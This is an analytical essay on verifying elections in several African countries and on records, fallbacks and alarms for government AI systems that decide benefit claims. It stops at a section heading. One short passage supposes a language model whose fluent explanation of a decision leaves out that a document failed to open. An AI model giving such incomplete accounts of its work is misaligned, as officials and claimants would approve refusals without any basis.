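*On the notion of "software independence" in voting systems* (Rivest and Wack, 2006) proposes that voting systems be software-independent, meaning that an undetected software error can't cause an undetectable error in the outcome. Any large program contains mistakes that its makers haven't found, and one of them might change who wins. In a software-independent system, someone could detect the wrong result from evidence outside the program.

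Rivest (2008), in *On the notion of 'software independence' in voting systems*, suggests a thought experiment to test for it. Imagine that you can secretly replace all the software with your own. If you could then change the result without fear of detection, the system depends on its software. African election equipment gets mixed results:

| System | What would reveal secretly replaced software? | Software-independent? |
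|---|---|---|
| Voting machine without paper | Nothing, because the machine holds the only record of the votes | No |
| Portal showing photographed result forms | The paper forms and the party agents' copies | Yes |
| Verification kit that keeps the only count of voters | Nothing, because nobody else has counted them | No |
| Verification kit, with officials also marking a printed register | The number of marks | Yes, for the number of voters |

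The verification kit is almost the same as Rivest's example of a computer that checks voters in at an American polling station without making a paper record of each arrival. Officials can show that the kit has miscounted only if they have another count. This matters for Nigeria's new electronic result sheet, which blocks an upload if there are more votes than verified voters.

Rivest thinks that testing and certifying software before it is used can't be enough, however thorough the work, because it is impractical to prove that a large program is free of errors, and confirming that a machine runs the certified version doesn't make that version correct. His advice is to "verify the election results, not the voting system". Nigeria's portal supports his view, since it had worked in 106 smaller elections before it failed in the presidential one.

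Rivest calls a system *strongly* software-independent if officials can also correct the error without rerunning the election. Kenya's results system met this standard in 2013, when a programming error multiplied the count of rejected ballots by eight and officials recounted them from the paper forms.

### Evidence that convinces other people

Noticing an error doesn't help much if the person who notices can't prove it. Appel and Stark (2020), in *Evidence-Based Elections*, illustrate this with touchscreens that print a paper ballot for the voter to check. In one experiment only 7% of voters noticed when the machine had printed a wrong vote. Suppose a hacked machine changes 5% of the votes in a contest:

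- 7% × 5% = 0.35%, so about one voter in 285 complains
- 93% × 5% = 4.65%, so the machine still steals nearly all the votes it set out to steal

Officials can't tell whether the voters who complain are right, mistaken or lying, and they are unlikely to cancel an election because of one voter in 285. Rivest would still count this system as software-independent, since some voters detect the fault. Similarly, a voter whom an algorithm wrongly deletes from the roll knows she registered only once, but she can't show anyone else that the software made the mistake.

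Appel and Stark therefore also want the system to always produce public evidence that the result is untrustworthy if a software error changes it. If the result is correct, officials should be able to prove it publicly, whatever went wrong with the machines. Stark and David Wagner had introduced the broader idea of evidence-based elections in 2012. It requires officials to find the true winner and give the public convincing evidence that they have done so. A certificate for the equipment can't provide that evidence, because it describes a machine before the election and not the votes people cast.

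Paper provides this evidence only if someone ensures that it is complete and intact, as *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017) notes. Malawi had paper records in 2019, but correction fluid covered the original figures. Appel and Stark want officials to carry out a "compliance audit" before relying on the paper. This would include counting the ballots sent out and the ballots used, spoiled and left over, and checking the seals and the records of who had the boxes. Kenya's commission would have failed an even simpler check in 2017, because it handed over more polling-station forms than it had polling stations.

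Software independence means that an error leaves traces, but it does not guarantee that anyone can afford to look for them, as *SOBA* (2011) points out.

### What signed forms and server logs can show

Party agents leave the polling station with signed copies of the result form before the figures enter any network. Anyone trying to hide a later change would have to alter the original, the published image and every agent's copy.

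This protection depends on the agents. If a party has nobody at a polling station, or its agent has taken a bribe, all the copies may show the same false count. The forms also can't show whether the people who voted were eligible.

Server logs can show when a form arrived, when it was published and which account changed a record. In 2022 Odinga's side alleged that somebody had held back forms and altered them before publication. According to the Supreme Court of Kenya, the commission replied that the time stamps showed each image going online immediately after it arrived. If the time stamps are genuine, nobody had time to alter the images on the server.

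But a log can't show that the votes on a form are right. If an official photographs a false form and sends it promptly, the log will show no problem. Whoever runs the system can also edit its log afterwards, which is why copied logs did little to help Kenya's commission in 2017. *Bayesian Tabulation Audits* (2018) argues more generally that computers are good at counting but bad at producing evidence that they counted correctly.

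A commission can make later edits to its logs much easier to detect by publishing a short code for each hour's log, computed with a hash function. Changing a single character in the log would produce a different code. The codes would not expose entries that were false from the start.

### How many forms are enough?

Checking every form in a country takes a small army, but a random sample can do much of the work. William Ruto's official lead in 2022 was 233,211 votes, across about 46,230 polling stations. Suppose that Odinga had really won, and that somebody had reversed the result by altering forms. Suppose too that nobody could move more than 200 votes on one form without its looking absurd. Each moved vote takes one from Odinga and gives one to Ruto, so a false form can change the gap by up to 400:

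- 233,211 ÷ 400 = 583.03, so the forger needs at least 584 false forms
- 584 ÷ 46,230 = 1.26% of all forms

If 1.26% of the forms are false, the chance that a random sample of *n* forms includes none of the false ones is about (1 − 0.0126)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is 236. Checkers who compared 236 randomly chosen forms with independent copies would therefore have about a 95% chance of finding at least one forgery.

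Ruto also had to win more than half the votes, and he cleared that bar by only about 70,000. A forger who merely wanted to avoid a second round would need fewer false forms, which makes them harder to find:

| Most votes moved on one form | Sample needed to catch a reversed result | Sample needed to catch a hidden run-off |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 118 | About 200 |
| 200 | 236 | About 390 |
| 400 | 471 | About 780 |

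Even the largest of these samples is less than 2% of the forms. The calculation relies on several assumptions, though:

- **The limit of 200 votes is realistic.** The average station had about 307 valid votes, so moving 200 of them would usually be very conspicuous. A large station could hide more.
- **Nobody can predict the sample.** The commission has to publish every form before anyone draws the sample, or a forger could avoid the chosen stations. Appel and Stark report that officials in Colorado roll dice at a public ceremony.
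- **Every chosen station has a reliable independent copy.** If a copy is missing, the checkers can't simply pick another station, because a forger would prefer stations without agents. They should treat the missing copy as a failure and open the ballot box.
- **The national total is the sum of the published forms.** Anyone with a spreadsheet can check this.

One false form might be a clerk's mistake, so it wouldn't prove that the wrong person had won. The sensible response is to check more forms, and all of them if necessary. A sample with no false forms could still miss a fraud too small to change the winner.

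Comparing forms also can't reveal a false count at the polling station, so somebody has to look at the ballots. Appel and Stark recommend a risk-limiting audit, in which officials examine random ballots by hand until the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough or they have counted every ballot. They calculate that about 80 ballots out of seven million would have been enough to confirm who advanced in California's 2018 primary for governor, and that each ballot would have taken roughly two minutes to check.

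That figure depends on having a computer record of each ballot that officials can match to the paper, which Kenya's hand count doesn't produce. Without such records, officials can still draw ballots at random and check whether the sample clearly favours the reported winner. This requires only the reported result and a list of where the ballots are stored, but officials have to examine more ballots, an expected 443 in the California example. Kenya would have needed a far larger sample because Ruto's lead was much narrower, at about 1.6% of the vote.

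Kenya could also recount whole boxes and compare the totals with the forms. The boxes from 236 average stations would hold about 72,000 ballots, half a percent of the national total. Recounting them in 14 days would be a lot of work for a court, but possible.

### Namibia's machines without paper

Namibians elected a president in November 2019 on voting machines that kept no paper record. Parliament's 2014 electoral law allowed voting machines only if each vote also left a paper record, and made the paper count prevail if it differed from the machine count. But the minister responsible brought the law into force without those two provisions.

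President Hage Geingob won with 56.3% of the vote. Panduleni Itula, who came second with 29.4%, went to court with four other candidates. In February 2020 the Supreme Court of Namibia (2020) ruled that the minister had acted unconstitutionally, because he couldn't allow the machines without the safeguards Parliament had attached to their use. But the judges left the result in place. They found little evidence for the reported malfunctions, which concerned 16 of 4,213 polling stations. They also noted that the commission had relied on an earlier High Court ruling in its favour, and that the challengers had raised the problem only a month before the vote.

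Itula's lawyer argued that without paper records there was nothing to review. The judges answered that Itula could have asked to open the machines, check the stored votes and look for tampering. Ndeunyema (2020), in *Vote, But You Cannot Verify*, objects that the court demanded evidence that such machines prevent a challenger from collecting.

Ndeunyema is right about the evidence. Opening a machine might reveal a broken seal or the wrong program, but if faulty software had stored a vote for the wrong candidate, the memory would contain only the wrong vote. Geingob's large lead is less reassuring than it would be with paper, because one error copied to every machine could affect the whole country. The court's point about delay is stronger, because if the candidates had sued early in 2019, a judge could have required paper ballots without cancelling anyone's vote.

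The commission told the minister in February 2019 that a paper trail was "the right thing to do", but that its supplier couldn't provide one in time. It did not tell the parties or the public.

### Congo's leaked results

In the Democratic Republic of Congo, good records of the December 2018 election seem to have existed, but no institution acted on them. CENI, the election commission, announced that Félix Tshisekedi had narrowly beaten Martin Fayulu. Days later, Congo Research Group's *Who Really Won the Congolese Elections?* (2019) published two leaked sets of results. One came from CENI's own database, through a whistleblower, and covered 86% of the votes. The other came from the Catholic Church, which had sent out almost 40,000 observers, and covered 43%:

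| Candidate | Official result | Leaked CENI data | Church observers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martin Fayulu | 34.8% | 59.4% | 62.8% |
| Félix Tshisekedi | 38.6% | 19.0% | 15.0% |
| Emmanuel Ramazani Shadary | 23.8% | 18.5% | 18.0% |

The missing 14% can't explain the difference. The CENI data gave Tshisekedi about 3 million votes, so even if he had won all 2.6 million missing votes, he would have had about 5.6 million, well short of his official 7.05 million.

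Some journalists had received the CENI data from people close to Fayulu, which was a reason to suspect forgery. Congo Research Group compared the data with the church's figures. The two differed by less than two percentage points in 22 of 26 provinces, though by up to 18 points in Tanganyika. The group also matched data from 15 voting sites, which contained more than 200 polling stations, against observers' local results. A forger would have had to invent about 49,000 rows of data within weeks and make them agree with a church tally that wasn't public. The agreement between the two sets of figures is therefore strong evidence that the official result was false.

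African leaders who met under the African Union's chairperson expressed "serious doubts" about the provisional results and asked the Constitutional Court to delay its ruling. But the court confirmed Tshisekedi's victory on 20 January 2019, as The Economist's *Amid allegations of fraud, Congo's high court confirms a new president* reports. CENI could have settled the dispute by publishing the results of each polling station. It had not done so by November 2019, according to the Carter Center's *Democratic Republic of the Congo 2018 Harmonized Presidential, Parliamentary and Provincial Elections*. The report concludes that important players at home and abroad apparently accepted a badly flawed election to get a peaceful transfer of power.

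Congo had no rule forcing its electoral commission, CENI, to publish polling-station results before a court could confirm the winner, and no court willing to compare those results with the observers' figures. Without these, better logs or more observers would probably have changed little.

### Guinea-Bissau's lost tally sheets

Guinea-Bissau had the opposite problem after its election of 23 November 2025. President Umaro Sissoco Embaló and his opponent Fernando Dias da Costa both claimed victory. On 26 November, the day before provisional results were due, the military seized power. Newsday (2025) reports that armed men broke into the election commission's offices the same day and took the tally sheets.

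On 2 December Guinea-Bissau's electoral commission said that it could not finish the count. Its deputy executive secretary, Idrissa Djalo, said that the men had taken phones and computers and destroyed the main server (African Insider, 2025). Somebody intercepted the sheets from the Oio and Cacheu regions on the way. Only the sheets from the capital survived, according to allAfrica's *Guinea-Bissau Electoral Commission Says Poll Results 'Destroyed' in Coup*.

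The commission had both paper and electronic records, but an attacker could reach most of them in a morning. If party agents, observers and a foreign server had each kept photographs of the forms, the count could have survived. Those copies would not have made the soldiers accept the winner. But International IDEA reports that opposition figures allege Embaló's side staged the coup to stop the count. If they are right, the copies would have removed much of the reason for the raid.

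### Photographing the forms

An experiment in Uganda suggests that telling officials an outsider will copy their results can also change what they do. Callen, Gibson and colleagues (2016), in *Improving Electoral Integrity with Information and Communications Technology*, studied 1,001 polling centres in the February 2011 general election. On election day, researchers delivered letters to the managers of 681 randomly chosen centres and none to the other 320. Some letters announced that someone would photograph the posted result form and compare it with the official figures. Others reminded managers that false reporting could bring a fine or five years in prison, and a third group contained both messages. The next day, researchers took smartphones to all 1,001 centres.

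At centres that had received letters, managers were more likely to post the forms, which the law required them to do. The winners' totals there were also less likely to end in two consecutive digits, such as 3 and 4, a pattern that people tend to produce when they make numbers up. President Museveni's share of the vote was lower too, but only in some versions of the analysis.

Because the researchers assigned the letters at random, the letters probably caused the difference in posting. The evidence that the letters reduced fraud is weaker, since the digits are only an indirect sign of fraud and the effect on Museveni's share depends on the method used to estimate it. The researchers oversampled counties that Museveni had won easily, so the results may not apply equally to the whole country.

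77.5% of the forms were missing. At that rate, an outsider with no party agents who picked 236 stations would find only about 53 forms to photograph. In the Kenyan example, the chance of finding a forgery would fall from 95% to about 49%, even if false forms were as likely to be posted as honest ones.

Photographs raise problems of their own, as Nigeria's rehearsal in November 2026 showed. The African Democratic Congress complained that 37,712 result images on INEC's portal had no visible metadata, the information a camera saves with a picture, such as the time and device. allAfrica notes that this doesn't prove anyone manipulated the forms or deliberately removed the data. Websites often strip metadata when they shrink or convert a picture. Metadata wouldn't prove that an image was genuine either, because anyone can edit metadata with free software.

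INEC could answer the complaint by keeping the original files and letting experts compare a random sample with the portal. For the real election, each kit could also display a hash, a code computed from the image file, right after taking each photograph, and party agents could write it down. If the original file later produced the same hash, everyone would know that nobody had changed it since. The portal would have to offer the original for download, because a smaller copy has a different hash.

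### A minimum record for an AI decision

When a government agency uses AI to decide about a person, it needs a record that would let somebody outside the agency reconstruct the decision. Buying terms can secure access to the old model, but the agency also has to save the details of each case as it happens:

| What to keep | What a checker could find out | Where it was missing or in doubt |
|---|---|---|
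| The documents the person submitted and the data the model received | Whether something got lost or changed on the way | Nigeria's exam answers, where the order on screen mattered |
| The exact version of the model | Whether an update changed the decision | Nigeria's exam servers, which ran two versions |
| The settings, including instructions and thresholds | Whether the agency applied the same rule to everybody | Congo's voter roll, where the matching threshold is unknown |
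| The full output, including any score | Whether it was a borderline case | Congo's suspected duplicates |
| What the official did, and when | Whether anyone really reviewed the output | Congo's reviewers, who had under a minute and a half per record |
| A copy outside the agency's control | Whether somebody changed the record later | Guinea-Bissau's tally sheets |

The outside copy is the hardest to arrange. Anyone may see a polling station's results, but an agency can't publish a sick woman's benefit claim. It could give her the complete record with the decision, as a party agent is given a copy of the results. It could also send a hash of each record to a court or an auditor general on the same day. The hash would reveal nothing about her illness, provided the agency first adds a long random number to the record so that nobody can guess the contents and check the guess against the hash.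 If the agency numbers the records in order, a deleted one will leave a gap.

We can apply Rivest's thought experiment here by supposing that somebody secretly replaced the model. If the decision depends on whether a person's income is below a limit, an official could add up the saved payslips and expose the wrong answers. But two honest officials may disagree about whether an asylum seeker's story is believable. When a model makes that judgment, the record can show only what evidence it had and how it treated similar cases, which makes a review possible but can't settle it.

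Sampling is also less useful here than in an election. If an agency wrongly refuses to pay 100 people out of 10,000, auditors who check 236 random decisions will probably find two or three of those mistakes. That is enough to reveal a problem, but more than 95 people would still be without their money. The auditors would have to use the records to find what those mistakes have in common, then search for everyone else in the same position.

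### The model's own account

A language model can write a fluent explanation of each decision. The explanation is worth keeping, but an agency that files it as the record, as it may be tempted to do, is relying on another output of the system under examination. Appel and Stark say that trusting a voting system's own electronic record amounts to "asking a defendant whether the defendant is guilty".

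An explanation can also mislead by leaving something out. If a model can't open a payslip and its summary doesn't mention this, the official may approve a refusal that has no basis.

The software around the model should therefore keep its own log of which files the model requested, which ones opened and what errors occurred. An official could then compare the log with the model's summary, and the system could automatically hold any case in which a required document did not open. An outsider should also keep a copy of the log, because the original can be edited as easily as an election server's log.

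### Logging under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's 2024 AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically throughout their working lives. High-risk uses include deciding who gets public benefits, marking exams and assessing asylum applications. Both the supplier and the organisation using the system must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. Regulators can demand to see the supplier's logs.

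The Act is most specific about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometrics. Their logs must include when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who checked the result. These rules do not cover the one-to-one verification that polling-station kits perform.

The logging duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, moves the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and exams, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

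The Act's logging rules don't require a copy of the logs outside the control of the supplier and the user, and the six-month minimum for keeping logs can be shorter than a legal dispute. Nigeria's Supreme Court took eight months to rule on the 2023 election, and South Africa's grant applicants have been in court since July 2023. The Act also says that the period must suit the system's purpose, so a regulator could argue that an agency has to keep its logs until the time for appeals has run out. National governments could remove the doubt by writing this requirement into their own laws.

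## What should happen when the machine stops?

When the machine stops, officials still have a queue of people to serve and need another way to do its job. This fallback needs its own rules, trained staff, materials and safeguards, but election commissions have often gone into polling day without some of them.

### Uganda's missing rule

Uganda's regulations of 24 December 2025 required officials to use the biometric kit to check each voter, to scan the code on the ballot papers before voting and again before the count, and to photograph the signed results form.

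The rules required a face scan if a voter's fingerprint didn't match, but they covered no other failure, such as a voter who failed both checks or a kit that wouldn't start. Officials were to look voters up in the register themselves only if they came without a card or slip, and even then had to enter the voter's number in the kit.

A presiding officer whose two kits weren't working at 7:00 therefore had no instructions for starting the vote. Failing to use the kit as required could bring a fine of up to 120,000 shillings (about US$36), three months in prison or both, and anyone convicted could never work for the commission again. A court would probably not have convicted someone for failing to use a machine that wouldn't start, but a temporary official couldn't be sure of that.

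The commission supplied the missing rule on election morning, three weeks after the regulations. The Electoral Commission of Uganda's *Guidance on Verification of Voters at Polling Stations* (2026), a one-page press release, told returning officers that if a kit "fails to start", voting should begin immediately using the National Voters Register. It referred to "the electoral laws and guidelines" but named no provision. So Uganda had the registers it needed for a fallback, but the December regulations did not provide for one.

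The order was sensible, since the alternative was to turn voters away, but it replaced only the kit's identity check and none of its other functions. It applied only to kits that didn't start, so it didn't cover a failure at noon. It also didn't specify whether officials should go back to the kit once it worked. If they did, the kit could accept someone as a new voter in the afternoon whom they had already ticked off on paper that morning. Ink on the finger would prevent a second vote if officials checked everybody's hands.

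A short rule in the December regulations could have prevented much of the delay. It might have required that, if neither kit had started 15 minutes after opening time, the presiding officer switch to the printed register, write down the time and ask the party agents to sign.

### Ghana's rule against voting without a machine

Ghana planned for machine failures before its election of 7 December 2012, deciding to stop voting wherever a verification machine broke down. Kujenga Amani, a website on peacebuilding in Africa, reports that the election regulations required every voter to pass a biometric check. The electoral commission's chair, Kwadwo Afari-Gyan, argued that suspending the vote would protect the election's credibility and avoid confrontations, according to Biometric Update's *In Ghana, a non-working verification machine means no voting*.

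The commission sent a machine and spare batteries to each of 26,000 polling stations and kept 7,500 machines in reserve. Many machines overheated or ran out of power. Changing the batteries made some machines freeze, reportedly for at least two hours. By noon President John Mahama was asking the commission to let people with valid voter cards vote where the machines had failed. The commission refused and told officials to continue the voting the next day where necessary, which they did at a few hundred stations.

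The refusal had a good argument behind it. If broken machines never lead to easier voting, nobody can gain extra votes by breaking one. But a saboteur can still gain by keeping the other side's supporters from voting, because some people who have queued all day won't be able to come back.

The ban also didn't fully work. There were persuasive reports that some stations let people vote while the machine was down, and the losing party made this part of its court case. An official facing an angry crowd may well improvise, and an improvised fallback has no safeguards. Debrah, Effah and Owusu-Mensah drew on 100 interviews and a survey of 500 voters in *Does the use of a biometric system guarantee an acceptable election's outcome?* (2018). They found that the system had raised confidence and deterred impersonation, but that malfunctions, human error and manipulation by polling officials cancelled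 out its benefits.

### Did broken machines make fraud easier?

*Biometric Identification Machine Failure and Electoral Fraud* (Golden, Ofosu and Sonnet, 2021) reports a large field experiment conducted during the same election with CODEO, Ghana's main coalition of domestic observers. The researchers chose 60 constituencies in four of the country's ten regions, then randomly picked 1,292 polling stations to receive an observer for the whole day and another 1,000 for comparison. After voting ended, researchers visited the comparison stations and interviewed party agents who had been there.

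Machines broke down at 17% of the stations with an observer and 35% of those without one. The observers had orders not to touch the equipment, so they can't have repaired it. Golden and colleagues conclude that somebody deliberately caused some of the failures, for example by stealing spare batteries or leaving a machine in the sun. Officials may also have taken more care to change batteries when someone was watching, which would produce the same difference without sabotage.

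The researchers then looked at ballot stuffing, which they recorded when a presidential ballot box contained more papers than the number of people who had voted:

| Stations with signs of ballot stuffing | Machine worked | Machine broke down |
|---|---|---|
| Observer present | About 3% | About 5% |
| No observer | About 3% | About 12% |

At stations without observers, about a third of the machines broke down, and the stations where they did accounted for roughly two-thirds of the ballot stuffing. A breakdown may have distracted officials while somebody stuffed the box. Voting in another person's name was also easier where officials continued with a paper check.

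The paper registers were unreliable too. At stations without an observer, the register had on average 21 more names than the commission's official figure, compared with two more at observed stations. Some of these copies may just have been out of date, but anyone who fell back on them would still have been using a list with extra names.

This is good evidence that observers reduced the breakdowns, because the researchers assigned the observers at random. The evidence that breakdowns caused fraud is weaker, because nobody assigned the breakdowns at random. The staff of a badly run station might both forget to change the batteries and miscount the ballots. Breakdowns were more common in closely fought constituencies (28%) than in party strongholds (20%), which is consistent with sabotage but doesn't prove it.

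Even the effect of observers may be smaller than it looks. Trouble could have moved from observed stations to others nearby and made the comparison stations look worse than usual. When the researchers used only comparison stations in constituencies that had few observers, the difference in breakdowns shrank from 18 percentage points to 11. Party agents may also have counted a rejected fingerprint as a breakdown when an observer wouldn't. The researchers reply that observers reported more of nearly every other kind of problem, so the agents were probably not exaggerating.

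The paper is a working draft with some figures still marked for checking, but the study's data are public, according to the BITSS page *Ghana Electoral Fraud Study (2012)*. CODEO's national estimate of breakdowns, 19%, came only from the 4,500 stations it observed. If the other 21,500 stations had the 35% rate found in the experiment, more than 8,000 machines failed nationwide, more than the commission had in reserve.

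The pattern in Ghana, whatever its cause, shows why the strength of a fallback matters. Someone who wants to cheat has a reason to break the machine if the paper check is much weaker, but little to gain if the two are about equally strong.

### Back to paper in 2016

At its next general election, Ghana abandoned electronic transmission of results and collated them on paper. According to the Wilson Center's *Solutions or Problems?*, the electoral commission said its electronic systems might have been compromised. The commission had been giving regular updates on the results but then went silent for several hours, which made some of the public anxious.

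The paper fallback for results worked better than the one for voting in 2012, partly because officials had to fill in signed result forms anyway and didn't need to learn a new procedure in the middle of the night. The commission's mistake was in communication. It could easily have issued a short statement every hour, even when it had no new results.

Ghana's electoral commission stopped using its system on suspicion of tampering, without waiting for it to crash. A fallback rule should cover such suspicions, because a hacked system may appear to work perfectly.

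### Nigeria's "communication failure"

Nigeria has written its fallback into law. In December 2025, its House of Representatives voted to require polling-unit results to be uploaded, with no exceptions. The Senate at first kept the old wording, which left the method to INEC. allAfrica's *Senate Amends Electoral Act to Accommodate Electronic Transmission of Results With Conditions* (2026) reports that on 10 February 2026, after public criticism, the Senate accepted electronic transmission but added an exception. President Bola Tinubu signed the new Electoral Act eight days later.

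Section 60(3) requires the presiding officer to upload the signed result form to INEC's public portal. If "communication failure" prevents transmission, the paper form becomes the primary source for collating and declaring the result. The Act doesn't define the phrase. The lawyer Collins Okeke points out in *The Electoral Act 2026* that it could mean no network, a weak network, a crowded server, a broken device, human error or deliberate interference.

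The best argument for the exception is that mobile coverage in Nigeria is uneven. INEC's chairman, Joash Amupitan, called network availability the major hurdle, according to TheNigeriaLawyer. An Arise News headline, *INEC Assures Nigerians 2027 Elections Will Be Smooth, Hybrid Transmission Ensures Inclusivity* (2026), presents the mix of electronic and paper results as a way to include everybody. Without a fallback, a village could lose its votes because no phone company had built a mast there. But deleting the exception might not have changed much. The Policy and Legal Advocacy Centre, a Nigerian research group, writes in *Electronic Transmission of Election Results in Nigeria* (2026) that a court could still have turned to the paper form under the House version.

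Critics fear that officials will claim a failure whenever an upload is inconvenient. 21st Century Chronicle's *INEC unveils draft guidelines for political parties* reports that the council representing Nigeria's political parties demanded compulsory transmission "without any provisos". Under the Act, an officer who wilfully frustrates an upload faces up to six months in prison or a fine of 500,000 naira. But Okeke notes that the Act doesn't require officers to document a failure when it happens. A losing candidate might therefore have to prove, months later and without any record, that the network was working at a particular school on a particular evening.

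Amupitan said in November 2026 that INEC's audit after the 2023 election had traced the worst problems with results to collation centres rather than polling units (INEC, 2026). This makes the fallback more worrying, because it sends the paper form through those same centres without a public copy to compare it with.

The phrase may also be too narrow. It would be a stretch to call the missing folder that stopped the presidential uploads in 2023 a communication failure, or to use the term if the new electronic result sheet blocks an upload because the figures don't add up. INEC maintains that the paper form is still the primary document, but a researcher at the Kimpact Development Initiative, a Nigerian election group, told lawmakers there had to be a way to reconcile the two forms, as allAfrica's *NASS Panel, PLAC Query INEC for Introducing New Result Verification Form* (2026) reports.

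While the bill was still before the National Assembly, PLAC listed questions that the law or INEC's regulations needed to answer:

- How soon after the count must the upload happen, and how should officials explain a delay?
- What counts as a failed attempt, and how many attempts must an officer make and log?
- Who certifies that transmission was impossible, and how do they record it?
- Must INEC publish a list of the polling units where uploads failed, with reasons?

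It also proposed that the presiding officer fill in an incident report when the machine fails, backed by technical evidence, and that courts never presume a failure without this proof. INEC could put much of this into binding regulations. In August 2026, though, the Kimpact group was still complaining that INEC hadn't gazetted its election regulations (Daniel, 2026, *Group seeks gazzetting of INEC election regulations*). On 1 December allAfrica was still asking what polling units with poor coverage should do.

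Defining the exception tightly seems better than removing it. The kit can store a result and send it later, so a missing network should usually delay an upload and only rarely prevent it. INEC could require, say, three attempts over two hours, including one from a place with known coverage. The kit could log each attempt automatically, and the party agents could sign a printed or handwritten copy.

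Publishing a list of failures would expose many false claims of machine failure. If 2% of polling units nationally reported a failure but 30 out of 100 did so in one district, that district should be investigated. There might be an innocent explanation, such as a broken phone mast, which the phone company could confirm.

### The parts of a sound fallback

These cases suggest six parts, most of which cost little compared with the equipment. The last column applies them to an AI model that decides benefit claims:

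| Part | Where it was missing or weak | For a benefits model |
|---|---|---|
| A defined trigger | Uganda had no rule for a dead kit | Four hours without service, or an alarm about wrong decisions |
| A named person who declares it | In Uganda, officials waited for headquarters | A manager at the ministry, with a deputy |
| A public log | Nigeria's Act doesn't require officers to document a failure | The start, end, cause and number of claims affected |
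| A check as strong as the one lost | Ghana's paper registers had extra names | A second official rechecks a random share of decisions |
| Rehearsal | Ghana's temporary staff had too little training | A day without the model, twice a year |
| Later reconciliation | Nigeria has two result forms and no settled way to reconcile them | A comparison of claims decided by hand with those decided by the model |

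Someone at the polling station should declare the failure. The presiding officer can see that a kit is dead, while a commissioner in the capital has to wait for phone calls. But an officer who can switch to a weaker check without anyone else's agreement can abuse that power. Requiring the party agents to countersign would help, as long as an agent's refusal is recorded and doesn't stop the vote.

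Making the fallback as strong as the check it replaces is harder. Officials can't tell from a printed list of names whether the woman at the table is the woman on the list. Photographs beside the names, ink on voters' fingers and agents who know the neighbourhood would help. Together these may be almost as effective as a fingerprint scan, but they take longer, so the fallback may also need extra staff or longer opening hours.

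A rehearsal of election technology should also test how officials respond when it fails. Iriekpen (2026), in *Is INEC Really Ready for 2027 Elections?*, reports that Yiaga Africa questioned why INEC's November trial had used polling units with relatively few voters and historically low turnout. INEC could learn more by including some busy units and telling their officials, without warning, that the network or the equipment has failed. Before the trial, the lawyer Inibehe Effiong had asked INEC to explain its plans for another breakdown, according to allAfrica's *INEC to Deploy Electronic Checks to Prevent Result Manipulation* (2026).

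Reconciliation means checking afterwards that the electronic and paper records together match the number of ballots. If a kit verified 200 people before it failed and officials ticked off another 100 on paper, the box should contain about 300 ballots. Software that has records of only the first 200 would treat the rest as fraud, so officials must be able to enter the people they checked by hand.

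### When a benefits model goes down

A ministry has more freedom than an election commission because it can pause for a day without cancelling anything, but it still has to decide whom to pay in the meantime. Suppose a model rechecks 100,000 recipients of South Africa's 370-rand grant every month and fails just before payday, when 5% of them no longer qualify. If the agency pays everyone as it did last month, it wrongly pays 5,000 people a total of 1.85 million rand. If it pays nobody, 95,000 eligible people go without the grant.

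Paying is the better default here, and the agency could recover some of the money later. New claims are harder because there is no earlier decision to fall back on. The ministry could make a small provisional payment to people who report having no other income, then check their claims by hand before the others.

A fallback helps only if it won't fail for the same reason as the main system. Uganda's spare kits didn't help because they needed the same log-in data as the original kits. A second AI model won't help either if it runs on the same supplier's servers or uses the same outdated database. Officials also need the claimants' documents, which even trained staff may be unable to read if the only copies are in the supplier's system.

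The manager who declares the failure should work for the ministry, since a supplier that pays a penalty for every hour of downtime has a reason to understate an outage. The manager also shouldn't be responsible for a savings target, because wrongly refusing people saves money.

### How to notice a silent failure

The fallback starts automatically only when the model stops answering, so the ministry needs alarms to detect when the model keeps running but gives wrong answers. The easiest one to set up tracks the share of claims the model rejects.

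A hypothetical ministry receives 10,000 claims a week, 200 from each of 50 local offices, and normally refuses 20%. Chance alone moves the national total of 2,000 refusals by about 40 in a typical week. If a fault doubles the refusals at one office from 40 to 80, the national total rises to 2,040, which looks ordinary. But refusals at that office typically vary by only about six a week, so 80 would be extraordinary. Nigeria's exam board missed its marking fault in 2025 because it compared only national figures.

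An alarm set at 57 refusals per office would easily catch this. Across the 50 offices, chance alone would cause about one false alarm every two months, which is tolerable. Real claims also vary with factory closures and harvests, so false alarms would be more frequent in practice.

Officials can't tell from refusal rates whether a model is refusing the right number of people but the wrong ones. To detect this, they have to decide some claims themselves without seeing the model's answer. Suppose they do this for 500 random claims a week and normally disagree with the model on 6% of them, or 30. If a faulty update raised the true rate of disagreement to 10%, they would expect 50 disagreements a week. An alarm set at 42 would go off in about nine out of ten weeks after such an update, with roughly one false alarm a year otherwise. Someone senior would need to review each disagreement, since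 either the official or the model could be wrong.

When an alarm sounds, a ministry could let the model's approvals continue and send only its refusals to officials, instead of switching the whole model off. That risks some overpayment if the model has also become too generous, but it protects people from losing money while engineers look for the fault. Afterwards, the ministry should review every refusal since the last week in which the blind checks looked normal.

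### Keeping people who can do the work

Officials who no longer decide claims will forget how, and a ministry that automated to save money will be tempted to let them go. If a claim takes 30 minutes by hand and an official has 30 hours a week for casework, one official can decide 60 claims a week. The workload then looks like this:

| What officials take over | Claims a week | Officials needed |
|---|---|---|
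| Everything | 10,000 | 167 |
| Only the model's refusals | 2,000 | 34 |
| Only urgent claims, if these are 10% | 1,000 | 17 |

Few ministries would keep 167 people idle in case of a breakdown, but they could keep them in other jobs and have each person decide three claims a week by hand. That comes to about 500 claims a week, enough for the blind checks. The work would take each person an hour and a half a week, which adds up to the time of about eight full-time officials.

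Three claims a week may not be enough practice, particularly for complicated cases. The ministry could check this in the rehearsals by timing the officials and having experienced colleagues review their decisions. It would also find out whether managers will release the officials from their other jobs at short notice, which it can't learn from a staffing plan.

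## Can the person affected challenge the decision in time?

A ministry can learn from spot checks that its model wrongly refuses 3% of claims, but the checks will probably miss any given claimant who was wrongly refused. That claimant has to object, and an objection helps only if somebody corrects the decision before the damage is done. Contestability is the practical ability to object and have the decision corrected in time.

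A losing candidate may challenge the whole election result, while a voter rejected by a biometric kit can argue only her own case. Either may have a right to challenge but be unable to use it, as happened to a presidential candidate in Uganda and to thousands of Kenyans whose fingerprints were in the wrong database.

### A petition that ran out of money

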